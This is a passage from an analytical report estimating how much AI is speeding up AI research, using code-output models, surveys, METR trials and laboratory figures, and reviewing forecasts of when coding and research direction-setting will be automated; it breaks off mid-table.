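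- The calculation adds specific savings to a general rule that already covers them. Greenblatt's exponent for labour presumably includes the ways faster workers save compute, so multiplying the laboratory's 1.9 by another 1.55 for smaller experiments would count some of the saving twice.
- Coding alone gives almost as large a speedup as full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speedup from AI that does all of the research, with a median of 8. Anyone who accepts both that median and a fivefold gain from coding has to believe that automating all the remaining work, including research taste, would add only a factor of 1.6.

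## Checking the estimate against what laboratories have measured

No company has reported a coding uplift as large as the example laboratory's 100, but Anthropic and OpenAI published enough figures in 2026 to try the same method on smaller gains.

Anthropic's figures from the first half of the year seem to contradict one another. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Yet in April, Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the document on abilities and risks published with the model, that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress.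 Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

### What eight times as much code implies

The example laboratory's calculation started from how much faster coding gets, which outsiders can't observe. Kwa starts from how much code people produce. If code output rises by a factor *M* and researchers divide their time well, then

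*M* = *g*^σ × *U*^(1−σ),

where *g* is the coding uplift, *U* is the researcher uplift and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. For each σ, Kwa finds the coding uplift that would produce eight times as much code, and from it the researcher uplift. The calculation assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else.

| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift needed | Share of the week spent coding | Researcher uplift |
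|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

At σ = 0.5, researchers code 23 times as fast but for about 7 hours a week instead of 20, so they produce only eight times as much code. They spend the saved hours on other work, which rises by a factor of 1.66. The harmonic mean of 8 and 1.66 is 2.75. At σ = 1, they still code for 20 hours and do the same amount of other work, and the geometric mean of 8 and 1 is 2.83. A low σ makes extra code less valuable, but it also means that researchers must have saved a lot of time while producing that code, and the two effects nearly cancel.

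They cancel this well only because 8 is close to *e*² (7.4), where the uplift hardly changes with σ. If code output rose thirtyfold, researcher uplift would be 5.5 at σ = 1 but only 3.5 at σ = 0.5. Even for an eightfold rise, the uplift depends heavily on what share of the work was coding to begin with. At σ = 1 it is 8 raised to the power of that share. The example laboratory got shares of 40% and 78% from different definitions of implementation, which would give uplifts of 2.3 and 5.1.

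Kwa's method also rules out an elasticity (σ) near zero. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who stopped coding could at most double their other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code as before. At σ = 0.3, they would be coding for less than an hour and a half a week. Kwa considers that implausibly little and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

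That supports the middle value for the example laboratory and suggests that Anthropic already had most of the gain that faster coding alone can provide. Raising coding uplift from 23 to 100 would increase researcher uplift only from 2.75 to 3.3, and R&D uplift from 1.7 to 1.9.

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway script more than writing the code for a large training run, so Kwa also tries a version that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. In this version, the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If the two kinds used to take equal time, low-stakes coding would now be about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast, which gives a researcher uplift of 2.5. Other plausible splits give an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

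### Code that adds little

All of this treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to a line from 2024, but AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's trial of AI tools in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a real rise of about 4.4-fold, and the version with two kinds of code then gives a researcher uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, although AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began.

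People also use AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, and the time it would have taken by hand overstates what that code is worth. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. In Anthropic's own, more useful example, Claude delivered over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it.

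I think the most serious objection is again that researchers may not divide their time well. If the true elasticity σ is 0.5 and Anthropic's researchers still spend half the week coding, but do it eight times as fast, their uplift is the harmonic mean of 8 and 1, or 1.8, rather than 2.8. Misallocation would also weaken the case against an elasticity near zero, since people can write far more code than their projects need.

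After these discounts, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note, thinks a single metric can't support that much confidence. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output may have risen only about 2.5-fold, which would imply a researcher uplift of 1.6. One reason to go higher is that AI also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work just 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.8 would become 3.2.

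### Do Anthropic's figures conflict?

Greenblatt's rule converts Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.8 into an R&D uplift of about 1.8, which gives an overall pace of 1.4. Eight times the code is therefore compatible with the system card's "well short of" a doubling. The two fit even better when the dates match. The system card came out in early April, when output in the latest full quarter was 5.8 times the old level. That gives a researcher uplift of 2.4, an R&D uplift of 1.6 and an overall pace of 1.3.

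The fourfold survey answer is harder to fit in. In the Redwood Research essay that contains his rule, Greenblatt takes it literally, as help equivalent to every employee doing everything four times as fast. R&D uplift would then be 2.15. With his weight of two thirds for algorithms, the overall pace would be about 1.75, close to the doubling that Anthropic said was far off. He thought this very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess in April was 1.55, and he believed that employees who had thought about the question in detail were closer to 1.5 than to 4. He also said that believing the 4 would move his median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to about 1.3.

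His explanation is that "productivity uplift" can mean several things. An employee might be estimating how long last week's work would have taken without AI. But without AI the employee would have chosen different work, so the answer exaggerates what the company would lose. Anthropic's wording, which referred to projects respondents would have worked on regardless, should have reduced this problem, though the company concedes that many of them may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

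Greenblatt also objected to the system card's separate claim that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic was observing, or about 40 if the observed uplift was 4. He estimates that slightly more than 5 would be enough. The two positions are closer than they look, because Greenblatt considers a labour exponent of 0.3 somewhat plausible. With that exponent, a fortyfold gain in labour speed would triple software progress, which would double the overall pace if software is half of it. Anthropic may simply have given compute more weight than Greenblatt does.

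### Trials and surveys

The best way to measure how AI affects programmers' speed is to randomly assign whether they can use it. METR did this task by task between February and June 2025, with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%, while the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools in that trial are now long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

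METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results available by February 2026, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR does not trust these numbers. Many developers were no longer willing to do half their work without AI for $50 an hour, so the most enthusiastic AI users stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

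A trial can miss a large speedup if developers hold back the tasks that AI helps with. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't speed up the others. The true speedup is 1.33, since 20 hours of work become 15. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no speedup. People who ran several agents at once also couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks the results are probably a lower bound. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

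METR's survey from early 2026 addresses the problem Greenblatt raised by asking about speed and value separately. It covered 349 technical workers, most of them outside the large AI companies. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. In METR's example, a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. By the speed measure, that researcher does 3.9 weeks' worth of work in a week, even though the website may hardly matter.

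Anthropic's figure of 4 is probably closer to a measure of speed than of value, and METR guesses the same. If speed and value gains were related at Anthropic as they were in METR's survey, a speed gain of 4 would correspond to a value gain of between 1.9 and 2.7. Kwa's method gives 2.4 for the same quarter. The agreement is encouraging, but I wouldn't rely on it much, because METR thinks its respondents may also have overstated their gains. Seven people claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

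Anthropic's earlier surveys, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were even weaker, with fewer than 20 respondents each. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR would prefer to survey managers instead of individual contributors, and to ask about value rather than speed.

Public code offers a check that doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own work. Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI, and Epoch AI added up the hours for each person and day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' active days contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure represents about two of only 101 days. The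 two quarters after that one had more data and were near 1%, which makes the later rise look steeper.

Still, on 75% of the days in that last quarter, the work would have taken less than 12 hours without AI. An engineer who produces 12 hours' worth of work in four hours of coding is three times as fast, so this doesn't contradict the surveys, but it makes a tenfold gain for the typical engineer by mid-2026 hard to believe. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The highest of the three AI judges' estimates was also typically 2.5 times the lowest, and an error of that size could move many days across the 24-hour line.

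### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Code, surveys and trials all measure what goes into research. If AI is speeding up software progress, the speedup should eventually be visible in the models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before it is trained to solve problems or follow instructions. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

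*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Until February 2026, loss fell by 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss can fall seven times faster without a sevenfold R&D uplift. It falls when a company uses more training compute or improves its methods, and a company can save up both for a later model. Suppose OpenAI's researchers found improvements at a steady rate for two years, but those improvements only reached a finished model in the following six months. Loss would barely fall for two years and then drop steeply, even though the researchers hadn't worked any faster.

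gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that something like this happened. OpenAI's president described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining during those years. After solving its pretraining problems, the company could apply the stored-up research and use processors that it hadn't been able to use well before. The commenter calls this the explanation to beat, and doesn't claim to know that it is true.

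OpenAI's numbers fit that account. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, about as much as the earlier trend line implies for the whole period up to February 2026. Loss therefore hardly improved for most of the baseline period, which makes almost any later progress look like a dramatic acceleration.

Broader measures of capability also moved less. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR tries to explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while two capability indices do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they make use of writing more text before they answer, which loss doesn't capture. Loss also misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which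 includes Anthropic's own curve. I therefore wouldn't derive an R&D uplift from the loss record, which is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026 but weak evidence about why.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI labour

By autumn, Anthropic was fairly close to doubling the speed of its research. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports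 that two later system cards gave figures of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model.

The most thorough evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team measured progress, including that of models Anthropic hadn't released, with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

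*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause of the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks that other factors played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this split, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

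We can apply the example laboratory's method in reverse to these numbers. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the overall pace to 1.72. If software accounts for half of AI progress, that pace requires an R&D uplift of 2.4, from which Greenblatt's rule gives the researcher uplift. The calculation assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

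| Pace of progress compared with before | R&D uplift from AI | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 2.9 | 4.0 | 13 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets higher numbers by a similar route. She estimates that software progress must be two to three times as fast to double overall progress, and squares that to get a labour gain of 4 to 9. She then raises the gain to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 from the latest internal models. Given the record of such self-reports, I put more weight on 5 than on 12.

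Faster coding can't easily explain even a researcher uplift of 5. With σ = 0.5, the example laboratory's researcher uplift can't exceed 4 however fast coding gets. At a coding uplift of 100, an overall researcher uplift of 5.1 would also require AI to make all the other work about 1.6 times as fast. That is plausible, since Anthropic's models were already suggesting better next steps than its researchers in some difficult sessions. But Anthropic in late 2026 would then no longer resemble a laboratory where machines do only the coding. Alternatively, σ could be higher than 0.5, or software's share of progress could be larger than half. With Greenblatt's figure of two thirds for software's share, the researcher uplift needed falls to 3.8.

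If METR's split is right, the result is also evidence about how soon compute becomes the limit. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a roughly twofold speedup from more labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears later. An R&D uplift of 2.4 is incompatible with the example laboratory's ceiling of 2, but not with its ceiling of 6.

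Much of this rests on the 80%, and there is a good rival explanation. Perhaps Anthropic just got the benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. Reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, had already caused one acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. In a comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025.

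METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration, which is some evidence for that view. But if AI caused a fifth of the acceleration instead of four fifths, the R&D uplift at Anthropic is 1.4 and the researcher uplift is 1.75, close to Greenblatt's guess from April. The next year of data should help distinguish the two explanations. A late benefit from reasoning training would leave Anthropic's progress at about its present speed, as happened at OpenAI after 2024, whereas AI labour should keep speeding it up as the models improve, unless compute or human judgment limits progress.

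## Forecasting when coding will be fully automated

Forecasts of when AI will do all of a real laboratory's coding have moved by years, both earlier and later, since April 2025. They moved partly because of new evidence, but also because forecasters corrected mistakes and changed what they meant by full automation.

### Superhuman coder and automated coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that does the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's specialty, but not thinking of experiments or deciding which to run first.

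The automated coder in the AI Futures Project's model also gets 5% of the compute, but it only has to match the existing staff. A present-day company that replaced all its human coders with this AI would code as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point where the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

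For a company with 100 engineers, a superhuman coder means 3,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, which together could do as much coding as 90,000 top engineers. An automated coder has to do only the work of the original 100, so a superhuman coder requires at least 900 times as much work from the same processors. Lifland's median estimate for going from human cost and speed to 30 times cheaper and faster was about 7 months at the 2024 rate of progress, with an 80% interval from one month to four years.

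A company that has just reached the automated coder milestone can have a coding uplift well above 1, because the uplift compares people who have AI with people who don't. Suppose AI does 96% of a company's coding 100 times as fast as people, but takes 25 times as long as they do on the other 4%. Working alone, the AI needs about as long as the human staff would without AI, so the company has just reached the milestone. If people do the 4% and AI does the rest, the work takes about 5% of the time people would need without AI, an uplift of about 20.

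### Extrapolating task lengths

The AI Futures Project's model has three methods for estimating when coding will be fully automated. The oldest uses METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best AI model had a time horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon needed for a superhuman coder was 10 years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

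They also gave a 40–45% chance that the doublings would get faster even without AI speeding up research, with each taking 10% less time than the one before. The table applies both patterns with 2,000 working hours per year and leaves out all other adjustments.

| Task length needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
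| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

If the doublings keep getting faster, the task length becomes infinite after 45 months, so even requiring tasks a thousand years long would delay the milestone only until the end of 2028. If they don't, each extra doubling adds four and a half months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* found that changing the AI Futures Project's parameter for this acceleration could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

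Doublings could get faster because the second month of a project doesn't require many skills that the first month didn't. An AI that notices and repairs its own mistakes could also keep working almost indefinitely. Greenblatt thinks this has already happened on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In spring 2026 he estimated that AI could do such tasks at about 20 times the length METR measured on its own mix of tasks, though he had expected a factor of 4. But Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that the recent speedup in METR's trend came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which can't continue at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute.

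The task lengths may also not carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the task length extrapolated from METR's data was 33 times the length in OpenAI's records and 41 times the length in Google's.

Lifland and Jurkovic had already allowed for a large gap, so this matters less to their forecast than it might seem. They thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real tasks that take the best engineers six months, which they translated into 10 years on METR's tasks, a factor of 20. A gap of 33 adds less than one doubling to that requirement. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which a fixed allowance doesn't cover. In the spring, Greenblatt had put the gap at only two or three.

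### Extrapolating coding uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods in August and gave the most weight to coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the gain above 1. If the uplift is *u* now, the milestone needs an uplift of *v*, and the gain doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂[(*v* − 1)/(*u* − 1)].

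Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
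| Uplift is now 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 160 | 7.3 | 37 | September 2029 |

The square-root rule gives an uplift of roughly 160 for a superhuman coder, so on this trend the stronger milestone comes about 16 months after the weaker one. The example laboratory's uplift of 100 would come in May 2029. Both dates are probably too late relative to the weaker milestone's date, because by then AI would be speeding up its own improvement.

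The present uplift of 2 is a compromise between 1.04, the low end of METR's later trial, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, and 4, the average in Anthropic's survey. An uplift of 2 fits well with Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, which puts the speedup in research engineering at about 1.4 at the start of 2026. If the gain of 0.4 had doubled every five months from then, the uplift would have been about 2.1 by mid-August.

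It fits badly with Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code output, which gave a coding uplift of 8 or 23 depending on the elasticity. An uplift of 23 would mean the automated coder had already arrived by mid-2026, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them. Kwa's figure is probably much too high for this purpose because it counts all code equally.

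The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so the doubling time is the most important input. The multiplier in Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's slower estimates. If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct, but it is too short if they exaggerate more as the tools get more impressive.

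The required uplift is the hardest input to observe, because nobody has seen an automated coder. The full model gives a median of 32, though its builders expect the true figure to be somewhat lower. The forecast date varies with the logarithm of the uplift, so halving or doubling Kokotajlo's figure of 20 changes the wait by little more than five months.

The full model lets the doubling time vary. The share of coding tasks that AI automates follows an S-shaped curve that would level off at 105%, so AI can do all of them at some finite level of capability. As AI approaches that level, each step of progress removes a larger fraction of the work people still do, and the gain grows faster than exponentially.

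### Extrapolating revenue

The third method assumes that customers pay more for more capable AI. So far, the leading developer's yearly revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much yearly revenue the leading developer would have once it had an automated coder, and extends the relationship to that point. Because the forecast is based on capability rather than calendar time, the date moves if data-centre construction slows down or AI speeds up research.

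The revenue threshold is very hard to guess. If revenue grows sixfold a year, which is in the middle of the forecasters' range, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the forecast date by about 15 months. Revenue also depends on how much computing power a company uses for customers instead of research, and on its profit margins, neither of which is much evidence about coding.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three different people had made the estimates, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but it concedes that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

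### Diminishing returns to software research

All of these forecasts need an estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development before the milestone. The model behind AI 2027 got this wrong by implicitly assuming that a constant twofold R&D uplift would make software efficiency grow twice as fast forever. That would be true only if improvements never got harder to find.

Suppose instead that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last, and that a fixed research staff completes the first doubling in 12 months.

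| Doubling of efficiency | No AI | Constant twofold uplift | What AI 2027's model assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Third | 48 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 48 months | 6 months |

The uplift halves every doubling time, but the doublings still get longer.

Real companies also hire people and buy processors. If a company's research effort doubled every year without AI, that growth would exactly offset the growing difficulty, and efficiency would double every 12 months. Adding a constant twofold uplift from AI would cut the next doubling to 7 months, but the three after it would take about 9, 10 and 11. The company's lead over where it would have been without the uplift would level off at one year. To keep doubling its efficiency every six months, it would need an uplift that doubled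 every year.

The assumption that each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last is pessimistic. METR's simpler model covers multiples from 1.2 to 2. With a smaller multiple, a constant uplift gives a larger lead, but the lead still eventually stops growing.

### How the forecasts moved

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's task-length model gave a median forecast of 2027 for the superhuman coder. Their second model started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and added time for each ability still missing. Lifland's median estimates included 18 months for longer tasks, 6 for working without ready-made tests and 3 for large codebases. Closing all the gaps would take about three and a half years at the 2024 pace, but they expected AI assistance to shorten this. The second model gave 2028 with Lifland's inputs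 and 2027 with Jurkovic's.

Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch estimated 2032 using the same method. They allowed 18 months for working without ready-made tests, three times Lifland's figure.

Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was already 2030, because he suspected his models had errors he hadn't found. In May he revised the two models' medians to 2029 and 2030, and the group later found a bug in how its code interpolated speedups. If the R&D uplift was 1.1 now and 8.5 at the milestone, the uplift halfway there should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The mistake had brought the forecast date forward by about nine months.

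With Lifland's median inputs, the December 2025 model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old task-length model had given January 2027 if the doublings in task length got faster and September 2028 if they didn't. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year delay from January 2027 to December 2031 as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone, including diminishing returns and the bug | about 2 years |
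| New estimates of task lengths and other inputs | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | about 1 year |

Only part of this reflected disappointing news about AI. Three of the five years came from modelling research differently.

After that the dates moved earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast trend in task lengths, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes that AI 2027's forecasters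 had moved towards FutureSearch's later date during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back.

Formal inputs don't explain all of the two-year difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. In a reply to a reader for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that much of it came down to "vibes". Kokotajlo feels that extrapolating from coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

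The August update, with its two new methods, moved the dates only slightly earlier. In a separate check, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this figure to about 75% in July. The group estimates that continuing at 75% would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, while 60% would mean early 2028.

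Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrived at a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of that by November below 4%. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By the model's definition, such a system is also an automated coder, so their forecast implies that coding will probably be fully automated in 2027 as well.

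The uplift method gives a similar date if METR is right about what caused the acceleration. The reverse calculation for Anthropic gave a researcher uplift of 5.1. If we treat that as the coding uplift in November and keep Kokotajlo's other two inputs, the automated coder arrives in October 2027. But AI's share of the acceleration is disputed. If it was only a fifth, the uplift was 1.75 and the date is a year later, in October 2028.

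Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have revised their forecasts too quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as an important cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that compute for experiments probably contributed. Under Greenblatt's rule, experiment compute would have to be about ten times its old trend to explain the whole acceleration, and about four times to explain half of it. A tenfold difference seems unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but a smaller one could easily explain some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI labour.

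### Forecasts from outside the group

In spring 2026 Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. In the Redwood Research essay on easily checked software tasks, he says he raised it because successive models had beaten his expectations, AI had completed software projects that would take people months or years, and he expected companies to train with much more compute during 2026. He calls the estimates unstable, and they predate METR's report on Anthropic.

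His numbers for coding alone are somewhat higher. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of the essay, lists an 11% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2026, 27% by the end of 2027 and 39% by the end of 2028. It lists 7%, 19% and 30% for full automation by the same dates.

His probabilities are low even though he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. He expected 90% reliability only on tasks that would take a person hours or days, and he thought little of AI research was so easy to check. An automated coder also has to do the work that is harder to check, and he thought the judgment this takes was improving considerably more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

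METR's simpler model, which Kwa built in February 2026, does not use task lengths or distinguish coding from research taste. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a fraction *f* of all AI research work is automated and people do the rest, so the labour speedup is 1/(1 − *f*), which is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast machines. The fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%.

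On such a curve, ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which allows a rough forecast. Kwa puts *f* at between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Going from the middle of that range to 99% raises the expression by 5.1. Each rise of 1 takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, or about 17 times in the middle case. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year and training compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, *f* reaches 99% after 5.7 years in the middle case, in September 2031. Using 4.5 or 67 instead of 17 moves the date to about the end of 2028 or spring 2034, respectively.

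The full simulation gives a median date of about 2032, because compute growth slows after 2029 and improvements get harder to find. Kwa deliberately made the model conservative by leaving out both ever-faster growth in task lengths and any gain from superhuman research taste. The date depends most on how hard improvements become to find and how much capability it takes to automate more work. The relative importance of labour and compute has little effect, since both are growing quickly.

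The 2032 forecast isn't directly comparable to Kokotajlo's May 2028 forecast for automating coding, because it is for automating 99% of research, which includes nearly all direction-setting. At the example laboratory, a machine that did all the coding and nothing else would have automated only 50% of the research.

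## Forecasting how long humans would keep choosing the directions

Once AI does all the coding, people keep choosing the research directions only until AI can do that as well as the best of them. To forecast how long this period would last, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would need to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher without any help from AI, and then worked out how much AI would shorten that time.

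### The work left after coding

In the first step, the research staff stays the same size, the company gets no new processors, and no training run may be larger than the one that produced the coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possibilities.

| What the coder still lacks | Chance | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | none |
| Skills that new training tasks could teach without extra compute | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
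| Skills that would take much more compute to teach | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
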